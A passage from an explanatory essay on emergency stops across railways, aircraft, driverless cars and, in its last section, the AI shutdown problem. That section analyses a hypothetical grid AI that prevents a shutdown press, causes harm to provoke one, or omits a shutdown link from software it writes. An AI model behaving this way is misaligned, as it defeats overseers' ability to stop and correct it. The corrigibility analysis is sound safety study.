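The driver has less power at a platform, where the alarm applies the brakes immediately and the driver can release them only after the train has stopped. This makes sense because someone may be caught in a door, and a platform is a good place to evacuate a train. If the alarm system is out of order, pulling the handle again brakes the train directly, wherever it is.

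The arrangement relies on the driver's judgement. A driver who wrongly dismisses an alarm can carry passengers further into danger, and nobody else on the train has the authority to make the driver stop. The rules allow this risk between stations but not at platforms, where an unnecessary stop does little harm.

### Forged stop signals in Poland

Polish railways used a radio-stop system, in which a radio signal applies the emergency brakes on all trains within range. On the night of August 25, 2023, someone sent the signal without authorisation near Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Similar incidents followed in other regions. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that officials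 counted nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed by the end of the weekend. On Tuesday, August 29, forged signals stopped another 25 passenger trains, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

Some of the transmissions included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Poland was a few weeks from an election, with a war in neighbouring Ukraine, and a deputy interior minister called the incidents an attempt at destabilisation. However, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reported that the cybersecurity site Niebezpiecznik thought the incidents were probably pranks. Sending the signal required no hacking because it had neither encryption nor authentication, and people had misused it before. Police arrested two men in Białystok within hours of one set of signals, one of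 them a police officer.

The signal lacked authentication because it had to stop trains quickly. A driver who finds the track blocked, or a signaller who sees two trains heading for each other, may have seconds to stop every train nearby. A password or a connection to a central server would add a step that could fail. Checking the sender would also have been difficult with simple analogue radios. The designers wanted anyone on the railway who saw a danger to be able to stop the trains, which nobody managed to do at Mikawashima.

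The operator, PKP PLK, said the signals had not endangered passengers and had only affected schedules. The deputy minister also said rail safety had not been threatened. But prosecutors charged the two men with causing an imminent danger to land traffic, an offence that carries a sentence of up to eight years.

The operator said in a statement carried by *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* that radio-stop was not part of rail traffic control. This was a reasonable defence, because a forged stop did not disable the signals that keep trains apart. But the sender of a forged stop doesn't know where each train will come to rest. Most stops will be harmless, though one could stop a train in a tunnel or throw standing passengers to the floor.

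The forged stops caused modest disruption by the standards of the Polish network. By comparison, a failure of electronic control systems in March 2022 led the railway to withdraw 457 trains and delayed another 1,328, many by more than two hours, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. The forgeries drew attention mainly because they were easy to carry out. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* cited a report that cheap, widely available equipment was enough.

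### Open stops and authenticated stops

Poland was already replacing its analogue train radio with GSM-R, a digital mobile phone network for railways. GSM-R connects only handsets with a registered SIM card, so an outsider with an ordinary transmitter can't send an emergency call. A GSM-R emergency call reaches drivers and signallers in the area as a priority voice call and, unlike the analogue signal, doesn't apply the brakes in its standard form. Drivers can therefore question a suspicious call, but they have to brake themselves when a call is genuine.

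The new system depends on more equipment. The old signal went directly from one radio to another, but a GSM-R call needs a working network and a handset that the network recognises. The European Commission's regulation requires GSM-R coverage in tunnels more than 1 km long, where a gap would be especially dangerous. In the Hokuriku Tunnel in 1972, train radio didn't work, and the crew had to rely on telephones placed every 300 metres. The old signal can still stop a railway's trains until the railway removes their old receivers.

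A stop that anyone can trigger is fast and hard to block, but easy to abuse. Requiring credentials makes abuse harder, at the risk that a genuine order fails. Suppose that a railway has *n* real emergencies a year, each causing harm *H* if the stop fails, and *m* forged stops, each costing *D*. If the credential check blocks a genuine order with probability *f* and keeps out all forgeries, it is worth having when

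*mD* > *nfH*

Suppose a hypothetical railway has 50 forged stops a year, costing €50,000 each, and five real emergencies, each of which would cost €100 million if the stop order were blocked. A check that prevented the forgeries would save €2.5 million a year. If it also blocked one genuine order in 100, it would cause an average of €5 million of harm a year, and the railway should leave the signal open. If it blocked only one in 1,000, the harm would fall to €500,000, and the check would be worth having. The example shows why a railway can tolerate many forged stops before it makes genuine ones even slightly less reliable.

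The formula treats *m* as a steady rate, but an attacker can choose it. Someone who wants to block military transport in a crisis could forge all their stops on one day, when each would do far more harm than usual. An average based on years of pranks is a poor estimate of that risk.

The passenger alarm, like radio-stop, needs no credentials, but it is harder to abuse because it affects only one train, the person who pulls the handle is on board, and the driver can override it. Radio-stop halted every train in range before any driver could intervene, and nobody could see the sender. The sender did have to be near the railway, which helped limit the damage. An AI service that accepted stop orders from anyone over the internet would lack that protection, since a single forged order could come from any country and halt the service everywhere. Its owner would have a much stronger reason than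 a railway to require credentials, perhaps from several keyholders, so that one lost key could not prevent a stop and one stolen key could not cause one.

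## Aircraft: flight controls that must work through a fault

An airliner in flight can't stop and wait when something fails, as a train usually can, because its wings produce lift only while it moves. It also soon leaves its course if nothing controls it. Its nearest safe state is standing on a runway, which may be hours away. Even losing every engine is less urgent than losing the controls, because a jet can glide for a good while from cruising height as long as the pilots can still steer it. Engineers therefore make flight controls fail-operational, and limit automatic shutdowns to functions the aircraft can fly without.

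### Computers that check each other

On most modern airliners, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A330 has five of these computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. Each has two channels with different software. One channel issues commands, and the other independently calculates what they should be. If the two results differ, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

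Comparing two channels can reveal a fault but not which channel has it, so the only sensible response is to disconnect. With three channels, the majority can outvote a faulty one and the system can keep running, as in two-out-of-three voting in process plants. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three different types of processor, because identical processors could all produce the same error at once, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

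The computers can also lose the data they rely on, so Airbus gives them simpler sets of rules, called control laws, that let the pilots keep flying with less help. In normal law, the computers block commands that would stall the aircraft by raising its nose so far that the wings lose lift. If data become unreliable, the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some of these protections. In direct law, the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick.

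Pilots have to be ready to take over when the automation disconnects. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The probes shared a design and failed together. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode without the usual stall protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died, although the speed readings had recovered within about a minute.

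### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators require any catastrophic failure, typically one that destroys the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), a training firm that explains the rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), puts the limit at about one per billion flight hours (1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour). The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an overall goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of the overall rate.

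Testing a single channel could not practically show that it meets this target, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. The rules also require designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic, so they cannot rely on a single channel.

Suppose instead that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing every channel is:

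| Independent channels | Chance of losing all of them | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times too high |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | 10 times too high |
| Three | 1 in a trillion | 1,000 times lower |

Three mediocre channels easily meet a target that no single channel could be shown to meet, but only if their faults are almost entirely independent. If a fraction β of faults disables all the channels at once, those faults alone occur β/10,000 times per hour. β must be below 0.001%, or one fault in 100,000, to keep that rate within one in a billion. The 10% used in the process plant example is 10,000 times that limit.

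Aircraft designers therefore add separate wiring and power supplies as well as dissimilar computers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists redundancy and isolation among the techniques of fail-safe design in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), and warns that using only one technique is "seldom adequate". (In aviation, "fail-safe" includes designs that keep working after a fault, which this reference calls fail-operational.)

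### Landing when the pilots can't see the runway

Automatic landing systems can be fail-passive or fail-operational. *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, a passage from a flight crew manual posted on a pilots' forum, defines the two by what happens after a fault. A fail-passive system leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path but doesn't complete the landing. A fail-operational system uses its remaining parts to complete the approach, raise the nose for touchdown and land.

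Most low-visibility approaches have a decision height, at which the pilots must see enough of the runway or climb away. If a fail-passive system disconnects below that height, the pilots have already seen the runway and can land by hand, or climb away if the view is too poor. In the thickest fog, there may be no decision height. When visibility is 75 metres, an aircraft landing at 140 knots covers that distance in about a second, which is too little time for the pilots to take over the landing. They can still climb away, but the engines take several seconds to reach full thrust, and the aircraft may hit the runway first. The lowest-visibility landings therefore need a system that can complete them after a fault.

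EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* gives two typical arrangements for flight controls that must work through a fault. One has two self-monitoring autopilots, so that one remains after a fault. The other has three autopilots, so that two remain and can still check each other. A hybrid design pairs a fail-passive autopilot with separate guidance that lets the pilot finish the landing by hand, usually shown on a transparent display in front of the windscreen.

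If part of the system fails above a set *alert height*, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew normally abandon the approach. If it fails below that height, the landing continues. An aircraft takes about 17 seconds to descend from 200 feet to the runway, so the system has to keep working through a fault for only that long. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* requires the chance of losing the whole system in this period to be "extremely remote", and calls for special care in design so that redundant parts can't disengage together. After one fault, the system has no spare left, so it becomes fail-passive.

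When a fail-passive system stops, it also has to leave the pilot with an aircraft they can fly without a struggle. The Boeing 737 MAX had a stop mechanism that didn't ensure this.

### A system that depended on one sensor

Pilots trim an aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the control column. On the 737, an electric motor does this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose if it rose too far in manual flight with the flaps up.

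MCAS determined this from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. On older 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption for MCAS, which was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back.

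Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, and its safety assessment rated the failure "major", two levels below catastrophic, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. But the Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) found that the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS.

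On October 28, 2018, engineers in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read 21° too high, but the installation test did not reveal the error. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta, until the crew stopped it with two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. After landing, the crew reported several malfunctions but did not mention using the switches.

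The next morning, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610. The cockpit displays showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Neither pilot recognised that the stabilizer was the problem. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six and a half minutes. The captain kept trimming it back up, which kept the stabilizer near a normal setting.

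The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts. In under 50 seconds, the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and about 4 is neutral. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS should have waited for the angle of attack to return to normal before acting again, but instead it reset whenever the pilot trimmed. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. It undid every correction short of cutting off the motor, even though it had no goal to protect.

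### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Within seconds, its left sensor read 74.5° while the right one read about 15°. The table covers the flight from when the autopilot disconnected, and combines the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) with its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

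| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects | 4.6 units |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | The crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS orders more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer doesn't move | 2.3 |
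| 05:41:47 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working | about 2.2 |
| 05:43:11 | The crew have restored the switches and trim up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends with the aircraft in a steep dive | about 1 |

All 157 people on board died. The cutout switches kept the third MCAS command from having any effect, but moving either switch also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots controlled with their thumbs. The stabilizer stayed well short of its earlier setting, and the pilots had to hold the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

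The remaining way to trim was a hand wheel connected to the stabilizer by cables. It was very hard to turn because air loads increase with the square of speed, and at 340 knots they are nearly twice what they are at 250. Pulling on the column also loaded the stabilizer's drive screw, which made the wheel even harder to turn. Slowing down would have eased the loads, but the engines stayed near takeoff power throughout. The pilots eventually restored electric trim, which also reactivated MCAS.

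A gentler stop was possible. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin saying pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches. This was in effect a controlled, category 1 stop, whereas the crew's was closer to category 0. At the rate the captain was trimming, returning to 4.6 units would have taken about 11 more seconds. That is easier to work out afterwards than it was in the cockpit, where the crew had false speed readings, a warning device shaking the captain's column, and alerts that the aircraft was sinking.

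Investigators still disagree about how much blame the crew and the aircraft each deserve. The Ethiopian bureau gave MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, objected that airlines had already had information on MCAS for four months. It also concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and said the bureau had left out the evidence for this. The aircraft should have coped with losing the sensor, regardless of what broke it.

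The previous generation of 737 had two switches, one to disconnect the automatic trim and one to disconnect the pilots' electric trim. If the MAX had kept this arrangement, a crew that knew which switch to use could have stopped MCAS and kept their electric trim, although the standard procedure was to use both switches. On the MAX, pilots could not switch off MCAS without also losing their electric trim. The aircraft could fly safely without MCAS, but it was much harder to fly without any electric trim. The same mistake is possible with the grid AI. If operators send commands to the generators through the AI's server, shutting down the server stops the AI but also leaves the operators unable to control the generators themselves.

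### Changes to MCAS

Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second accident. In November 2020, FAA (2020) ordered changes to the aircraft because one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and cleared it to fly again once airlines had made them. Boeing summarised the main changes to MCAS:

- It acts only if both sensors agree.
- It acts only once in response to a false reading.
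- It can move the stabilizer only so far that the pilots can still overcome the effect with the column.

Comparing the two sensors makes MCAS fail-passive. When they disagree, the software can't identify the faulty one, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The other two changes help if both sensors are wrong in the same way, because pilots can still control the aircraft after a single, limited push and no longer need to find the right switch within seconds. European regulators reviewed the whole flight control system, not just MCAS, and how pilots interact with it, according to EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

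### Copies of a model as spare channels

An engineer who wants an AI to control something that can't safely stop might copy this approach and have several AI models check each other. How much that helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports experiments in which three copies of one model each judged the same teammate. All three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence would predict for Anthropic's Claude models, and 3.5 times as often for GPT-5.4-mini. If each copy were wrong one time in ten, independent copies would all be wrong in one case in 1,000, while the Claude copies would all be wrong in between one in 210 and one in 54. All three Claude copies would then share between 5% and 19% of any one copy's errors, whereas the flight computers in the earlier example could share only 0.001% of their faults.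 These shares differ by a factor of thousands, though the comparison is loose because a misjudgement isn't a crashed computer.

Most of the excess came from some cases being harder than others. The same cases may well be hard for a different model, so replacing the copies with different models solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. An engineer who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

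It also matters whether the models give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers reveals a fault when the wrong answers differ, so the system can at least disconnect, but it can't reveal an error they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of such shared errors. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer, corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

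Mixing models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested groups of three or five programs that language models had written for the same task. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more when combined with other models than with further copies of themselves. Changing the prompt or programming language made little difference. But redundancy delivered less than half the benefit it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

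For now, a second AI model is a poor substitute for a dissimilar flight computer. A better backup would be something like direct law, with fixed rules that are simple enough to test thoroughly and would keep working in cases the model couldn't handle.

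## Driverless cars: when stopping in the road is the hazard

A car, unlike an aircraft, can stop almost anywhere within a few seconds. If its software can no longer track its surroundings, stopping is usually better than driving on. But other vehicles can hit a car that stops on a fast road, and a car that stops on a narrow street can delay an ambulance. Whether it is safe to switch off a driverless car therefore depends on where it stops and on how many others stop there too, since fifty cars may block a street that one would not.

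### What a driverless car does when it can't continue

A *minimal risk condition* is the state a driverless car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Engineers call the move that gets it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. The term is defined in SAE J3016, the document that sets out the levels of driving automation. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) points out that this definition only describes a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal.

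In a car with driver assistance, the driver takes over when the software fails. A robotaxi (a driverless taxi, usually level 4 on the SAE scale) has nobody on board to do that, so the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Remote staff can help, but they may not be watching when something goes wrong. Part of the car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, at least for long enough to stop.

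Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. The ranking appears in a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. It allows for three main responses:

| Response | What has to keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic from behind, or a blocked road |
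| Pull over | Also the sensors, map and software needed to find a clear place and reach it | Moving near people and traffic with a fault |
| Continue to a depot or other safer place | Nearly the whole driving system, under stricter limits | Driving for longer with a fault |

Cruise's cars also had a backup system that could steer them out of a junction while slowing down. But a car that had lost its whole primary driving system could only stop in its lane, so the most serious faults left cars blocking traffic.

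### A pullover with a pedestrian underneath

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She suffered severe injuries.

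Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Just before impact, most of her body was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensors that help locate objects, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It therefore ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't register this because of an error in its map, so the car drove on.

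The software got the location wrong, and better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped by itself. After a collision, it already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person.

A simpler check cut the manoeuvre short when it detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. It triggered a stop about 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

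Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any collision it detects. The halting rule, *pH* > *D*, supports this. Waiting blocks traffic for a few seconds (*D*), while moving could kill someone trapped under the car (*H*), so the car should wait even if the probability *p* that someone is there is tiny. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic encouraged Cruise's designers to make the car clear the lane quickly. If this conjecture is right, pressure to avoid blocking traffic contributed to a more harmful stop.

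California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover. Cruise's law firm found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems had probably disrupted the playback in three meetings and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said that with its software update the car "would have remained stationary".

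### Cars waiting at dark traffic lights

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was. Two years later, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, blocked streets in the same city by staying stopped.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that the car can cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog. The company had adopted these checks when its fleet was smaller.

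Waymo (2026) gave California regulators more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides at about 5:55. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the threshold regulators use to identify a car that can't proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to move it by hand. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. SFCTA, a San Francisco transport agency, described the total as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is a count of stops, not cars.

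The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments:

- A Waymo car blocked traffic near the burning substation when the first fire crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. By Waymo's account, its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals at that time.
- Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
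- A third blocked a fire unit on its way to a building fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.
- Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

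Reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending a service doesn't clear its cars from the road, because they still have to get to a parking place or a depot, possibly through more dark junctions. The fire crews needed a way to get stopped cars moving. Their usual procedure is to try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release it for a firefighter to move.

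### A hundred cars at once in Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode (2026).

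Police blamed a suspected "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers. They reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into traffic. One man told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that he had spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road, with large trucks speeding past on both sides. His calls to the number on the screen in front of him kept getting cut off. The car was stationary and presumably stable, so it may well have met the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition.

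China then suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) reports that the authorities have also proposed a road safety law with specific duties for driverless vehicles and their makers.

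### Why stopping a fleet is harder than stopping a car

Robotaxis from one company share software, maps and a network, and those in one city also share its power supply and weather, so a single problem can stop many of them at once, just as sensors in a process plant can fail together. If the stops were independent, this would practically never happen. Suppose each of 800 robotaxis stopped in its lane once every 1,000 hours, for 15 minutes. With independent stops, an average of 0.2 cars would be blocking a lane at any moment, and there would practically never be a hundred doing so at once.

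The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can go around one stopped car or take the next street, but not if robotaxis have blocked the next street too.

Remote help runs short at the same moment. Suppose ten remote workers serve the 800 cars and each request takes a minute, so together they can answer 600 an hour. Normally each car sends one request every two hours, which makes 400 an hour in total, and the workers keep up.

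In a blackout, each moving car sends four requests an hour. The queue grows until only 150 cars are moving, which together send 600 requests an hour. The other 650 wait an average of 65 minutes each. About half the fleet is stuck within the first 15 minutes.

With these figures, the company has three ways to avoid the long queue:

- It could employ more than 50 remote workers, though only about seven would be busy at any moment on a normal day.
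- It could reduce requests from four per car per hour to fewer than 0.75.
- It could take 650 cars off the road before the queue forms. The remaining 150 would wait only a minute or two for each answer, and nearly as many cars would be moving as with the full fleet.

Taking cars off the road early therefore reduces service very little, because most of them would soon have been stuck anyway. The figures are invented, and Waymo's real fleet did much better than this imagined one, with fewer than two long stops per car in 11 hours. Koopman still told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

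### Changes since the blackout

Waymo has made two changes that match this analysis. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars have more context and make fewer requests. Its staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. With fewer requests, though, remote workers will have fewer chances to catch a car that is about to cross at the wrong moment.

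Neither change helps if the cars lose contact with the remote workers altogether. The San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do so for much longer. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked California to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with city agencies.

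Idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car can wait in traffic as a precaution for only so long before it lacks the power to pull over.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars caused jams on flooded streets on November 18, 2026. This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. A flood and a blackout are too different for a fair comparison, but the queue calculation supports reducing the fleet early.

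If an operator itself ordered all its cars to stop immediately, the result would be much like what happened in Wuhan. During the blackout, Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. That order makes sense when the cars can still drive safely. If an attacker had taken control of the steering, or an update had made the cars fail to detect pedestrians, every extra minute of driving would be dangerous, and stopping them all in their lanes could be the better choice. An operator therefore needs both kinds of stop and a way to tell quickly which one to use.

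## The shutdown problem: designing an agent that accepts being switched off

None of the machines described so far had a reason to stay on, not even MCAS. An AI agent that plans ahead can have one, because preventing a shutdown may help it finish its task. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need to feel fear to have this reason.

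An AI whose mission is to keep a service running always has a reason to avoid being switched off, because every minute of downtime counts as a failure, whereas a coffee robot has that reason only until it delivers the coffee. The strength of the reason depends on how well the AI expects the fallback to work. If the grid AI's goal is for the city to have power, and it expects the control room to do nearly as well without it, it has little reason to avoid a halt. The reason disappears entirely only if the control room would do just as well, in which case nobody would need the AI.

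(In this literature, words like "prefer" and "reason" describe what an agent would choose. They imply nothing about feelings.)

### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what it would take for an agent to accept correction. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them
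2. does not manipulate or deceive them
3. repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new agents it creates

The shutdown problem concerns an agent with a single shutdown button, a case simple enough to analyse. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job.

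Soares and colleagues would prefer to build an agent that has no reason to look for ways around shutdown. They reject the obvious solution, penalising tampering, because the agent would still gain from staying on. It would therefore have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover, and a very capable agent may find one.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Researchers usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One way to get the agent to accept shutdown is to give it some utility for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button, but the right amount is hard to choose.

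Suppose the grid AI expects 100 units of utility if it keeps running. There is an even chance that the operators will press the shutdown button, and the AI could give up 5 units to prevent this. If it gets a fixed reward *R* for shutting down on request, it expects 50 + *R*/2 units from leaving the button alone and 95 from preventing the press. The AI therefore prevents the press if *R* is below 90. If *R* is above 100, it does better by pressing the button itself. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

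A shutdown reward between 90 and 100 works only until there is a change in how much the AI can expect to earn by running. If it finds a way to earn 200 units by continuing to run, a reward of 95 is far too low.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way round this. He imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or of the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion. The version in *Corrigibility* achieves this with a correction term, which the designers add to the shutdown reward:

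correction = E[normal utility, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown reward, if somebody presses]

E[…] is the expected value, and the agent calculates both terms separately for each action it considers. With the correction, a press is always worth exactly as much as no press, even if the agent's prospects double, so the agent won't give up any reward to raise or lower the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and only the shutdown reward depends on what it does next.

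### Why an indifferent agent lets the button break

The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the grid AI is writing new software for the city's batteries. It can include a link that stops the batteries when someone presses the button, or save a little effort by leaving the link out. It has no reason to include the link, even though without it the batteries would keep discharging after a shutdown, which rates as a disaster under the shutdown reward.

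| | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown reward, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The AI leaves out the link because this saves one unit of effort and the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown. The agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to maintain it.

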